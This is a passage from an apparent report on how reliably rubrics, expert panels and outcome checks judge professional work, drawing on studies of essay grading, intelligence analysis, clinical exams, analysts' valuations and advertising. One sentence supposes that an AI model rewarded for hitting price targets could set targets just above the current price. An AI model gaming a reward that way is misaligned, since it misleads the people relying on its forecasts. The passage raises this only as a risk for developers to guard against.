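An overall agreement figure can hide criteria on which judges hardly agree. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, report agreement separately for each criterion, using answers that German students wrote after searching the web. In the economics tasks, students gave arguments on personalised nudges to save energy, a pilots' pay dispute, where a start-up should move, and whether a town should build a wind farm. Two to four trained student assistants marked each of the 370 answers.

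The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Cohen's kappa, can handle more than two judges and missing marks:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose pairs of judges disagree on 10 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, and would disagree on 40 per cent if the verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.75. On scales with more than two points, large differences count more than small ones. Baumartz and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as good and 0.68 as only tentatively acceptable.

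| Criterion | Nudging | Pilots | Start-up | Wind park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a serious attempt (yes/no) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Refers to the stated problem (yes/no) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion (yes/no) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Number of arguments (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Argues coherently in economic terms (yes/no) | 0.17 | not marked | 0.36 | 0.36 |
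| Gives arguments for and against (yes/no) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Average of all criteria except the first | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In the nudging column, as one might expect, judges agreed fairly well on whether a student had made a serious attempt (0.68), less on coherence (0.30) and hardly at all on the quality of the economic argument (0.17). Whether an answer reaches a conclusion is also a formal yes-or-no question, but agreement on it was close to chance, apparently because one rater applied the criterion differently.

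The order also changes from task to task. In the pilots task, coherence had a much higher alpha than any of the yes-or-no criteria. The judges were unanimous on whether an answer was a serious attempt for 93 per cent of answers. Alpha for that criterion was still low, partly because nearly all of those verdicts were "yes", and such an imbalance lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa.

Agreement depends heavily on the criterion, but Baumartz and colleagues found no systematic pattern by type of criterion. A developer therefore cannot predict agreement from whether a criterion looks factual, and has to measure it.

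Narrow criteria seem to improve agreement. In four medical tasks, most criteria concerned whether the student had named a particular diagnosis, test, treatment or complication. Judges reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of the 72 medical criteria, compared with 5 of 31 in economics. The medical judges were doctoral students, so greater expertise may explain part of the gap. A few of the narrow medical criteria still had an alpha of about zero.

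Explicit rules may help too. Nagl cites three examiners marking essays for the Thai bar exam, whose agreement was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulations were explicit. However, Nagl also points out that coarse scales raise agreement partly by discarding information. Simplifying a criterion until everyone agrees can do the same. "Gives a reason for the growth rate" will produce more agreement than "Gives a good reason for the growth rate", but it accepts any reason, however bad.

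The last row of the table shows that judges usually agreed more on the average over the criteria than on the individual criteria, because a judge's harshness on coherence may cancel out her generosity on the number of arguments. Two judges can therefore agree that an answer deserves 0.6 while disagreeing about what is wrong with it. Agreement on the average may be good enough for ranking answers, but disagreement on the criteria undermines the claim that a rubric records the reasons for a judgement.

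### Intelligence reports

Intelligence analysis is more like the valuation memo than an exam is, because analysts draw conclusions from incomplete evidence and there is no answer key. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, American intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis, now in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Among other things, analysts must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, reports that supporters and many critics agree that the standards are necessary but insufficient for good analysis, and that they raise the minimum quality of analysis, if not the quality of the best work.

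Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested whether people could apply these standards consistently. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays who held or were working towards a research degree. Over four days, each person scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine criteria from an official rubric, slightly adapted, with detailed descriptions of poor, fair, good and excellent work. In two hours of training, they marked sample reports and argued until they agreed on how to apply the criteria.

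Even so, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.37. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

Much of the low reliability came from one criterion, which asked whether the report used effective visual information "where appropriate". Dropping it raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same as keeping it and adding three more raters (0.77). A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to look for bad criteria before paying for more raters.

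Afterwards, some raters questioned the rubric's validity. They felt that it rewarded headings and other visible signs of method, whether or not the reasoning was good. One said that a report could score very well for its clear message without answering the question. The raters were new to intelligence work, and professionals might be more consistent. But real problems are also harder than the ones in the study, which came with all the information needed to solve them.

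### Checklists and clinical skill

Medical schools have compared criteria with holistic judgement for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between short stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor playing a patient. The examiner may tick off items on a checklist (such as "asks about sleep"), give a global rating of the whole performance or of a few broad qualities, or do both.

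In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors at two psychiatry stations. The experienced doctors did best on the global ratings and worst on the checklists. A likely explanation is that an expert recognises what is wrong after a few questions and skips the rest, while a student asks everything and earns the points. If so, such a checklist measures thoroughness, and training people to score well on it could make them work more like beginners.

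This result suggests that checklists increase agreement but reduce validity. Regehr and colleagues had already found that checklists could do worse than experts' global ratings on both. In their test of surgical skills, the global ratings were more consistent from station to station and a better measure of the candidates' level of training. Giving the examiners a checklist as well did not improve their global ratings.

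*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* also found poor reliability for a checklist, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with a global rating of the same 144 people. A nine-item scale of broad competencies had a correlation of 0.85 with the global rating. This contrast exaggerates the broad scale's advantage, because two overall impressions of one performance are bound to be similar. A separate knowledge test is a more independent check, and its correlations with the three measures differed little: 0.27 with the global rating, 0.24 with the competency scale and 0.14 with the checklist.

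Wood and Pugh dispute the general conclusion, pointing out that the belief that checklists are weak rests mainly on the two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations in exams for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, scores rose equally with training on checklists and global ratings. Global ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station.

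*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on taking ultrasound images of the heart. Both instruments distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its higher reliability may be due to scoring each item on a five-point scale, since most checklists use yes or no. The task may also matter, because even an expert must obtain the standard views of the heart and can't skip steps as they might in an interview.

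Hodges and colleagues therefore showed that a checklist can penalise expertise, but not that checklists generally do. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* finds that scores from the two methods rise together and concludes that there is no best way to run these exams, though it cites growing evidence that ratings of broad domains are more reliable. But *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, raises the possibility that generic global scales represent clinical expertise too narrowly.

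Some examiners have tried to match the scoring method to the candidate's level of training. According to *Competence by Design*, Canadian specialist exams with a practical or oral part have moved from checklists to global ratings to reward thoughtful answers over complete ones, though completeness may be a better aim for junior learners. Developers who want a model to work like a senior analyst face the same choice between checklists and global ratings. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the safety concern that a candidate can earn many marks on a checklist, miss something essential and still pass.

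### What averaging several judges can fix

The Melbourne raters were unreliable one at a time and reliable as a group because their individual errors partly cancelled out. If one judge has reliability *r*, and the judges' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For the 17 law professors it gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96, which is the figure Nagl reports for the average of their grades. The table applies the formula to three groups of judges. For the essay readers, it uses the median correlation between readers as the reliability of one reader.

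| Judges | One judge | Three | Five | Fifteen | Number needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay readers without criteria | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 9 |
| Raters of intelligence reports with a rubric | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Law professors without a scoring guide | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 3 |

Most of the gain from adding judges comes from the first few. A developer who has only one expert mark each answer therefore misses a large and fairly cheap improvement, provided the added judges work separately. Nagl notes that markers who have seen an earlier grade tend to mark closer to it, so a second opinion formed that way adds less than the formula predicts.

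Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. Suppose a padded memo deserves 60 points out of 100, but every judge is impressed by its length and adds 10. Each judge also makes a personal error, typically of 12 points in either direction. Averaging divides the typical personal error by the square root of the number of judges, so it falls to 12 / √9 = 4 points with nine judges and to 2 points with 36. But as judges are added, the average settles at 70, not 60. Two such panels would agree closely with each other, though both would score the memo about 10 points too high. This is a real danger in law, where Nagl finds that grades rise with the length of an answer, its legal jargon and the neatness of the handwriting.

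An average can also hide a reasonable difference of opinion. The two executives' scores for the kettle advertisement, 1.0 and 0.55, average about 0.78, which neither of them believes is right. If they belong to different schools of thought, like the essay readers of 1961, a bigger panel will produce a steadier average, but it will depend on how many members of each school the developer hired. When several grades are defensible, Nagl recommends checking a model grader against the whole set of acceptable grades instead of a single one.

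## Financial analysis checked for errors and against outcomes

A valuation memo can be checked for errors and against outcomes, as well as judged by a panel. Anyone with the company's accounts can check the memo's arithmetic, its sources and whether its assumptions are consistent on the day it appears. A year later, they can compare its forecasts with the company's earnings and share price. Neither check settles whether the analyst asked the right question, or whether her judgement was sound given what she could have known at the time.

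### Errors in brokers' valuation models

The memo on the pump company used a one-line version of discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation. In a fuller DCF model, the analyst forecasts the company's free cash flow for each of the next several years. She converts each amount into today's money by dividing it by (1 + *r*) once for every year she must wait, where *r* is the discount rate. She then adds a terminal value, which stands for all the cash that arrives after her last forecast. If cash grows at a steady rate *g* from then on, the formula is

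terminal value = (cash flow in the last forecast year × (1 + *g*)) / (*r* − *g*)

She discounts this too, adds everything up, subtracts the debt and divides by the number of shares.

Green, Hand and Zhang (2016), in *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, audited 120 discounted cash flow models from reports that US brokers issued in 2012 and 2013. They classed departures from valuation theory and slips in building the model as errors, and doubtful economic assumptions as questionable judgements. The median model had three errors and four questionable judgements. Correcting a major error changed the average valuation by between −2 and 14 per cent, depending on the error.

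The pump company can illustrate the difference between an error and a questionable judgement. Suppose the analyst forecasts five years of cash, starting at $50 million and growing by 3 per cent a year, and keeps 3 per cent growth for the terminal value. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the five years are worth $211 million today and the terminal value $789 million, which again makes $1 billion, or $20 a share. If she mistakenly discounts the terminal value for four years instead of five, it rises to $852 million and the shares seem to be worth $21.26. A careful checker will find that error. If she instead assumes that cash will grow by 7 per cent for ever, her judgement is questionable even if her arithmetic is correct, because the company would eventually outgrow the economy.

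The memo rubric's criterion on arithmetic would catch the slip in discounting, but it would miss an error of theory in which the arithmetic is correct. For example, an analyst might discount all of a company's cash flow at the return that shareholders require, even though part of that cash belongs to lenders. Catching common errors of theory is probably the best use of a rubric in finance.

The audit also shows a risk for developers who treat published professional work as an answer key, because a model that learned to imitate these brokers' reports closely would also learn their mistakes. The count of questionable judgements deserves less weight than the count of errors, since it depends on what the auditors considered questionable.

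### Full marks for $20 and for $16.55

Terminal values often make up most of a DCF valuation, and they depend on a growth rate that nobody can look up. In the table, the analyst keeps her discount rate and five yearly forecasts the same and changes only the growth rate she assumes for the years after year five.

| Growth after year five | Terminal value today | Value per share | Compared with the $16 market price |
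|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $598 million | $15.23 | 5% below |
| 2% | $651 million | $16.55 | 3% above |
| 2.5% | $714 million | $18.12 | 13% above |
| 3% | $789 million | $20.00 | 25% above |
| 3.5% | $881 million | $22.30 | 39% above |

She could defend 3 per cent growth by expecting pump sales to keep pace with the economy, or 2 per cent by expecting the company to sell the same number of pumps every year and raise prices with inflation. If she gives either reason and shows the value at a discount rate of 9 per cent, her memo meets all six criteria and scores 1.0. But the shares look like a bargain at 3 per cent growth and are barely worth the cost of trading at 2 per cent.

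A rubric writer could remove the ambiguity by requiring 2 per cent, but would then be making the judgement that the client is paying the analyst to make. Requiring a table like this one would be more honest, but the client couldn't decide from it whether to buy, because its values fall on both sides of the market price.

### Target prices a year later

Many reports by brokers' analysts include a target price, the analyst's forecast of the share price, usually in 12 months' time. *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports* (Asquith, Mikhail and Au, 2003) covers 1,126 reports written between 1997 and 1999 by 56 analysts at 11 investment banks. Every analyst had earned a top ranking from the magazine *Institutional Investor*. Few of their target prices came from DCF models. About 99 per cent of the reports mentioned a multiple of earnings or a similar measure, and only 13 per cent mentioned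 any form of DCF.

Ben-David and Chinco likewise find that analysts typically set price targets by multiplying the earnings per share they expect by the company's price-to-earnings ratio over the past year or two. If analysts expected the pump company to earn $1.25 a share and its shares had been trading at 16 times earnings, they would set a target of $20. These past ratios explain 91 per cent of the variation in analysts' targets. Much ordinary professional work would therefore fail a rubric taken from a finance textbook, because the analysts had not used the method the rubric requires.

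Whether that would be unfair depends partly on whether the textbook method forecasts better, and Asquith and colleagues found no sign that it does. Share prices reached the target in 52 per cent of reports that used DCF, and in 48 to 55 per cent of those that used earnings multiples, depending on the multiple. Many reports used several methods, so this is a weak test of any one of them, but it doesn't support a criterion such as "Uses a DCF model".

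*Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) studied analysts' target prices from 2000 to 2009. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 45 per cent. That is much larger than the effect of correcting a typical major error in a DCF model, so a memo free of mistakes can still give a target far from the actual price. The targets were also too optimistic, implying returns that exceeded the actual returns by an average of 15 per cent.

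Even an outcome test requires someone to decide what counts as success. In this study, 38 per cent of share prices met their targets at the end of 12 months, but 64 per cent met them at some point during the year. An investor who had to sell on a fixed date would need the lower figure, while one who could sell at any time might find the higher figure more useful.

Analysts can also improve their record without forecasting any better. In the reports from the 1990s, shares reached 74 per cent of targets that predicted a rise of up to 10 per cent, but less than a quarter of targets that predicted a rise of 70 per cent or more. An analyst whose bonus depended on hitting her targets could set them just above the current price. A model rewarded for hits could do the same, so replacing a rubric with an outcome test does not remove the risk of reward hacking. Scoring the size of the error would close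 this loophole, though it would still favour cautious targets over informative ones in years when prices moved little.

### How many forecasts it takes to show skill

Suppose an average analyst's shares meet 38 per cent of her price targets after 12 months, as in the study by Bradshaw and colleagues, and a good analyst's shares meet 48 per cent of equally ambitious targets. If each analyst sets 15 targets a year, an average analyst has about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least nine right by luck, and a good analyst has only a 25 per cent chance of doing so. A firm with 90 average analysts and 10 good ones can therefore expect about six average analysts and two or three good ones to get at least nine right in a given year.

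A longer record helps, but slowly. Let *p* be the average analyst's hit rate and *q* the good analyst's. To have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the good analyst, and only a 5 per cent chance of mistaking an average one for her, an employer needs roughly this many independent forecasts:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

With *p* = 0.38 and *q* = 0.48, the answer is about 150 forecasts, or ten years of work at 15 a year. The table also covers the case where the 15 results in each year are correlated, as they will be when one analyst covers one industry. If the correlation between any two results is 0.2, 15 forecasts provide only as much information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.2), or about four, independent ones.

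| Good analyst's hit rate | Independent forecasts needed | Years, if results are independent | Years, if their correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 37 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 48% | 150 | 10 | 38 |
| 43% | 590 | 39 | 150 |

An AI model can write memos on a thousand companies in a day, but all thousand forecasts would share one year's market. With the same correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much evidence as five independent results. Comparing each share with the market as a whole would remove much of the shared movement. If the correlation fell to 0.01, the thousand forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 90 independent results. Testing the model on past years is quicker, but its training data may include news of what happened.

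Researchers make up for the shortage of forecasts by pooling thousands of analysts. This can show that skill exists without reliably identifying who has it. In *Lured by the Consensus*, Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017) ranked the analysts covering each company by how accurately they forecast its annual earnings between 1992 and 2015. Analysts in the more accurate half one year tended to be in it again the next year, and those who did well on one company tended to do well on the others they followed. The ranking used each analyst's last forecast before the earnings announcement, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from updating later rather than from better analysis.

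The evidence on target prices is more mixed. Bradshaw and colleagues found lasting differences in ability, but called them economically weak. Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker (2012) studied 16 countries in *Target Price Accuracy* and emphasized the differences more. They found that analysts were more accurate if they had a better past record, had more experience or worked at a large broker. Skill is easier to see in earnings forecasts, plausibly because earnings depend mainly on the business, while a share price also depends on what other investors will pay.

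Analysts also show skill in their recommendations to buy or sell. Kellogg Insight's *Bucks Not a Matter of Luck* describes research by Mikhail, Walther and Willis, who found that analysts whose recommendations had been profitable tended to keep giving profitable ones. Crane and Crotty's *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?* (2020) classifies most analysts as skilled, though some much more than others. In their analysis, almost any analyst can profitably interpret news, and the best stand out partly by producing new information, which no rubric can list in advance.

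### What investors and employers reward

Asquith and colleagues came close to testing a rubric against the market. They counted the positive and negative remarks each report made on 14 subjects, including revenue growth, management, competition and risk, and subtracted the negative total from the positive. They decided against recording how strong each remark was because readers might disagree about the difference between a "large" and a "very large" improvement.

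This crude count helped to explain how share prices moved in the five days around a report's release. Each additional positive remark was associated with a return about one percentage point higher, after allowing for changes in the analyst's earnings forecast, recommendation and target price. A negative remark had almost three times the effect of a positive one. Only nine of the 28 kinds of remark had a clear effect in the expected direction when all were entered separately, and criticism of management seemed to go with higher returns. The total count was more useful than most of its components, as with the formulas that Dawes studied.

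These results don't show that a good report contains as many arguments as possible. Analysts probably find more good things to say when the news is good, and about half the reports came out within a few days of another announcement about the company, though the main results held for the other half. The pattern also failed for upgrades, the reports in which analysts raised their recommendation. Most importantly, a price movement shows that investors reacted to a report, but not whether they were right to.

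According to Michaely and colleagues, investors give too much weight to the average forecast and too little to the more accurate analysts. A strategy of buying shares that those analysts had upgraded and betting against those they had downgraded returned 0.9 per cent in the month after the recommendations changed. Bradshaw and colleagues found that investors responded no differently to target prices from analysts with a good recent record, which may be sensible if such records predict so little.

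Employers also have other priorities. After interviewing analysts and their supervisors, Green and colleagues concluded that analysts make genuine mistakes but also respond to their incentives, and nobody pays them directly for a textbook-quality DCF model. Asquith and colleagues mention the common explanation that analysts are optimistic because their pay depends on trading commissions and on fees from the companies they cover. Those companies are also an important source of information. Only 0.5 per cent of the recommendations in Asquith and colleagues' sample were to sell.

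A brokerage and its clients may therefore want different rubrics. A developer who hires former bank analysts to write criteria should tell them whose purpose the memo serves. Otherwise, they may write criteria that serve their former employer's purpose.

### One set of data and 164 analyses

Experts still reach different results when they have no commissions or clients to influence them. In an experiment called the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, 164 teams of researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same 17 years of trading records for a European stock-index future. Every team that finished became a co-author, so none had a reason to look for a striking result.

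One task was to estimate the yearly change in the market's efficiency, meaning how closely its price moves resembled a random walk. The median answer was a fall of 1.1 per cent a year. The middle half of the answers spanned 6.7 percentage points, about twice the spread that sampling error would produce, and one team reported a rise of 74,491 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from reasonable choices. Some teams compared price moves over seconds with those over minutes, while others compared days with months, and the shorter intervals tended to show declining efficiency. Teams agreed more on questions that left them fewer choices, such as the trend in a market share.

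The 42 investors who valued one company from the same page of facts also disagreed widely, but they gave quick estimates, while these researchers had months. Most of the researchers underestimated how much their answers would differ from other teams'.

Some checks were associated with closer agreement among the teams. The spread of their answers was a quarter smaller among papers whose results were one standard deviation easier to reproduce from the team's code and data, and a third smaller among papers that reviewers rated one standard deviation higher. Several rounds of feedback cut the spread by 47 per cent. This is good evidence that checkable criteria and review can remove extreme answers, but weaker evidence that they lead to correct ones, because teams that read the same comments may move towards the same convention.

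### What professional codes require

Professional codes cover the part of an analyst's work that can't be judged by an audit or a later share price. The CFA Institute, which awards the best-known qualification for investment analysts, requires its members to be diligent and independent, to have a reasonable basis for their recommendations, and to distinguish fact from opinion. A supervisor can check some of this by asking for the analyst's research or looking for opinions presented as facts.

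These rules set a minimum standard of conduct but do little to help rank two competent memos. The analyst who chose 2 per cent growth and the one who chose 3 per cent both had a reasonable basis. Judges would also probably disagree about whether a memo has a reasonable basis.

The phrase does direct attention to what the analyst knew when she wrote. Suppose the pump company's shares rise to $25 because a rival unexpectedly buys it. The memo's target looks cautious in hindsight, but the takeover is not evidence of whether 3 per cent growth was a sensible assumption. If the shares instead fall to $9 because the biggest customer leaves, a fair reviewer would ask whether the analyst could have foreseen it, perhaps from a footnote in the accounts about a contract due to expire. To judge that, the reviewer needs the documents that existed on the day of the memo and should not know what happened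 next.

The reviewer also needs to know what the client wanted. A correct estimate of $20 a share would be of little use to a client deciding whether to lend the company money. A lender gains nothing from faster growth once the company can repay, and needs to know how likely the company is to run out of cash in a bad year.

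## Advertising copy checked against sales and clicks

A target price takes a year to test, and the result depends heavily on the market. Advertisers can often test an advertisement sooner by showing two versions to similar groups of people and comparing what they buy. Few professions can check their work so directly, so advertising is a good field for studying whether written criteria, or the experts who might write them, can predict success.

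### Five pairs of commercials

In copy testing, researchers show an advertisement to a sample of consumers and ask them questions about it, usually before the advertiser pays to run it. Research firms have long disagreed about which questions to ask. In *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, Haley and Baldinger describe how the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, tried to settle the disagreement with sales figures. An experiment covering every aspect of copy testing would have cost about $2 billion, so the foundation began with commercials whose sales results were already known.

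The foundation wanted ten pairs of new television commercials. Both commercials in a pair had to be for the same established brand, and one had to have clearly outsold the other. The sales figures came from split-cable tests, in which a cable system sends different commercials to different homes and researchers track what each group buys. By 1989 the foundation had found five pairs, all for food or health and beauty products, and the better commercial in each had sold 8 to 41 per cent more. Researchers then tried six methods of copy testing on people who had never seen the commercials, and finished the project in 1990.

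| What researchers measured | How often it picked the better seller |
|---|---|
| Viewers call the commercial one of the best they have seen recently | 93% |
| How much viewers like the commercial, on average | 87% |
| Viewers recall the brand when told only the type of product | 87% |
| Viewers say it told them something new about the product | 87% |
| Viewers' overall rating of the brand, on average | 84% |
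| Viewers can repeat the main point | 60% |
| Viewers have heard of the brand, with or without a prompt | 40% |

The success of liking as a measure surprised the industry, which had generally believed that an advertisement's charm had little to do with its job of selling. Haley and Baldinger add that likable commercials were informative as often as they were entertaining. A kettle advertisement might therefore win over as many people by giving the boiling time as by making a joke about the mug.

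The percentages are less certain than they look. The 93 per cent is 14 correct answers out of 15, from three methods that used the same five pairs. A worthless measure has a 1 in 32 chance of identifying all five winners, and the project tried 35 measures, so about one could be expected to get a perfect score by luck in a single round. The foundation also left out pairs with similar sales, so the project can't show how often a copy test would indicate a winner between two commercials that sell equally well.

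Haley and Baldinger concluded that their data gave no grounds for rejecting any measure. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, reanalysed the results and rejected most of the measures for general use. About half of those that survived had nothing to do with liking, and later tests led them to favour measuring how far a commercial changes viewers' preferences. Du Plessis and Foster, in *Like the Ad. Like the Brand?*, observe that many of the papers against liking came from research companies that felt it threatened their own methods. Dubitsky and Walker, in *Why Liking Matters*, analysed a large database of copy tests and found that liking correlated moderately with other validated measures and was useful alongside them.

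All the measures in the table are reactions from hundreds of consumers. An expert scoring the rubric item "The joke is charming" has to guess what those consumers would say.

### A rubric of 195 principles

In *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) tested something much closer to a rubric, a list of 195 principles that Armstrong had condensed from a century of research on persuasion. Most of the principles apply only under stated conditions. One is not to mix rational and emotional appeals in the same advertisement, which might count against putting a joke before the kettle's boiling time. The list also draws on a finding that humour does harm when people think hard about a product and there are strong arguments for it.

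The researchers used 96 pairs of print advertisements, each pair for the same product and brand. All were for practical products that buyers think about carefully, because the researchers expected the principles to work best there. Seventeen novices trained for about an hour, then marked the advertisements. For each relevant principle, an advertisement got 2 points for applying it well, 1 for applying it imperfectly, 0 for ignoring it and −2 for violating it. Five people marked each pair, and the researchers dropped any principle on which fewer than three gave the same mark. They combined the remaining marks using weights they had fixed in advance. The winner of each pair was the advertisement more readers could describe the next day.

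*Persuasion Principles Index* (Green, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016), a reply to critics, added results for small groups of practitioners. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | One judge | Judges combined |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' unaided judgement | 54.1% | 59.0% (563 people) |
| Unaided judgement of people with advertising experience | 55.4% | 63.9% (144 people) |
| The 16 of them recruited from agencies and an advertising department | 59.7% | 63.7% (groups of three) |
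| Copy test asking about intention to buy | not given | 57.0% to 59.4%, depending on how answers were combined |
| Novices using the principles | 61.0% | 74.5% (groups of five) |

One novice with the list did only slightly better than one practitioner without it, but the advantage was large when five people used the list together. Combining the judgments of 144 experienced people gave almost the same accuracy as combining those of three practitioners, which suggests that they shared many of their errors. The list seems to have corrected some of these errors, perhaps by making raters look at things they would otherwise have ignored. The experienced judges were also badly overconfident, expecting to be right 85 per cent of the time.

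The comparison with copy testing is less fair because participants said what they would buy, but their answers were scored by what other people remembered. The participants also had to imagine shopping when the advertisements first ran, between about 1981 and 2002.

Some critics worried that Armstrong had used evidence from the same collection of advertisements when he set the weights. Green and colleagues therefore tried weighting the list's 85 headings equally, and accuracy fell only to 72.4 per cent. O'Keefe (2016), in *Evidence-based advertising using persuasion principles*, accepted that the study showed such a scoring system was feasible, but was not convinced that it showed the principles themselves predict success. A total score can predict well even if many of the principles behind it are useless. By the researchers' own count, 21 per cent of the principles rest on a single experiment.

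Memory is also an imperfect substitute for sales. Armstrong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.52 between recalling an advertisement and intending to buy the product, and infer that the two would agree on the better advertisement about 76 per cent of the time. If the index picks the more memorable advertisement 74.5 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to cases where memory and intention disagree, it will pick the one that makes more people intend to buy in

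(0.745 × 0.76) + (0.255 × 0.24) = 0.63

or 63 per cent of pairs. Some of those people will never buy anything.

Wright (2016), in *Predicting what?*, agrees that recall should correlate only weakly with sales, but argues that it may still be the better measure because small effects on sales can't be distinguished from random fluctuations.

### The same principles tested on sales

Hartnett, Greenacre and colleagues (2020), in *Extending validity testing of the Persuasion Principles Index*, applied the index to 242 pairs of television commercials and compared the scores with sales, using data from Mars, the chocolate and pet food company. The commercial with the higher score sold better in 55 per cent of pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 61 per cent), which is not significantly better than chance. Armstrong's procedure for removing unreliable ratings did not improve the result.

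The first study's interval was 66 to 83 per cent, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the second study changed the outcome (sales instead of recall), the medium (television instead of print) and the type of product (cheap items that people buy with little thought) all at once. *Extending validity testing of the Persuasion Principles Index* therefore recommends using the index only under the conditions of the original test. The principles may well help to sell a $39 kettle in a magazine but do little to sell a chocolate bar on television.

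Errors in the sales figures could also make a useful index look unreliable. Suppose the index picked the better commercial 74.5 per cent of the time. It would seem right only 55 per cent of the time if the sales figures were wrong about which commercial was better in about 40 per cent of pairs. That might happen if the two commercials in many pairs sold almost equally well, but it is a high error rate to assume.

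The statistical questions also differ between the two groups. In *Creative that sells*, Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) coded 312 television commercials for more than 150 creative devices and looked for links with short-term sales. No single device explained much, and many of the most and least effective ones differed from those in a 1986 study that used the same list. They concluded there is "no one simple cookbook".

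Armstrong's group had already objected to studies of this kind, because devices tend to appear together and nobody can separate the effects of so many. Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 cases per item supports the objection, since fitting weights to 150 devices would require at least 2,250 commercials. Many weak criteria were useful when added together in Dawes's formulas, but the 2020 study tested such a total against sales and found little relationship.

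### Marketers' guesses and jurors' prizes

If criteria predict sales badly, relying on experienced marketers instead may not help a developer. In *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*, Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) asked marketers around the world which television commercials had sold more, and the marketers did no better than chance. Hartnett and Kennedy gave the details in a later talk, *How's Your Judgement?* (2017). About 700 decision-makers at a global consumer goods company and its agencies made around 2,200 predictions, of which 51 per cent were correct. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the group as a whole had little skill, if any.

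People with experience of the product category were slightly better at picking winning commercials, as were those in marketing or consumer research roles. Years in the job and responsibility for approving advertisements made no difference.

Noise in the sales figures would lower the marketers' scores too, and marketers may know other useful things, such as whether a line suits the brand or will cause offence. But when a marketer adds "Gives a persuasive reason to buy" to a rubric and scores an advertisement against it, her experience is weak evidence that the advertisement will sell.

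Industry awards are a third standard, besides criteria and sales. A guide by the agency Ogilvy & Mather cites a 2010 analysis by Peter Field in which campaigns that had won creative awards gained more market share than others for the same amount of advertising. The agency sells creative work, so it has an interest in this result, and juries may more readily admire campaigns that are already succeeding. The American Marketing Association's *The Impact of Creative Strategy on Advertising Elasticity* (2022) gives a counterexample. Burger King won an Effie, a prize for effective advertising, in September 2021 for a campaign during which its sales had fallen. Sales might have fallen further without the campaign, though critics thought the result embarrassed the award. Showing whether the campaign worked would require comparing people who had seen it with similar people who had not.

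### How many customers a fair test needs

Such comparisons need a surprising number of people. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online experiments by American retailers and brokerages that had spent $2.8 million on the advertising. The median 95 per cent confidence interval for the return on that spending was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 25 per cent might therefore have had a true return anywhere from −25 to 75 per cent.

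*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the difficulty with a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, so to earn a 25 per cent return, the campaign must bring in 35 cents of extra sales per person, or 17.5 cents of profit. Customers spend $7 each on average during the campaign, but most buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation is $75, more than 200 times the 35-cent difference the advertiser is trying to detect.

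Suppose she shows the advertisement to one group and not to another of equal size. With the same 80 and 5 per cent chances as in the calculation for analysts, she needs this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × ((1.645 + 0.84) × 75 / 0.35)² ≈ 570,000

That shows only whether the advertisement sells anything, but a copywriter usually wants to know which of two versions sells more. The same formula gives the number of people needed in each group to compare a version that brings in 35 cents a person with one that brings in somewhat more.

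| How much more the stronger version brings in | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 cents | 2.3 million |
| 20% | 7 cents | 14 million |
| 10% | 3.5 cents | 57 million |

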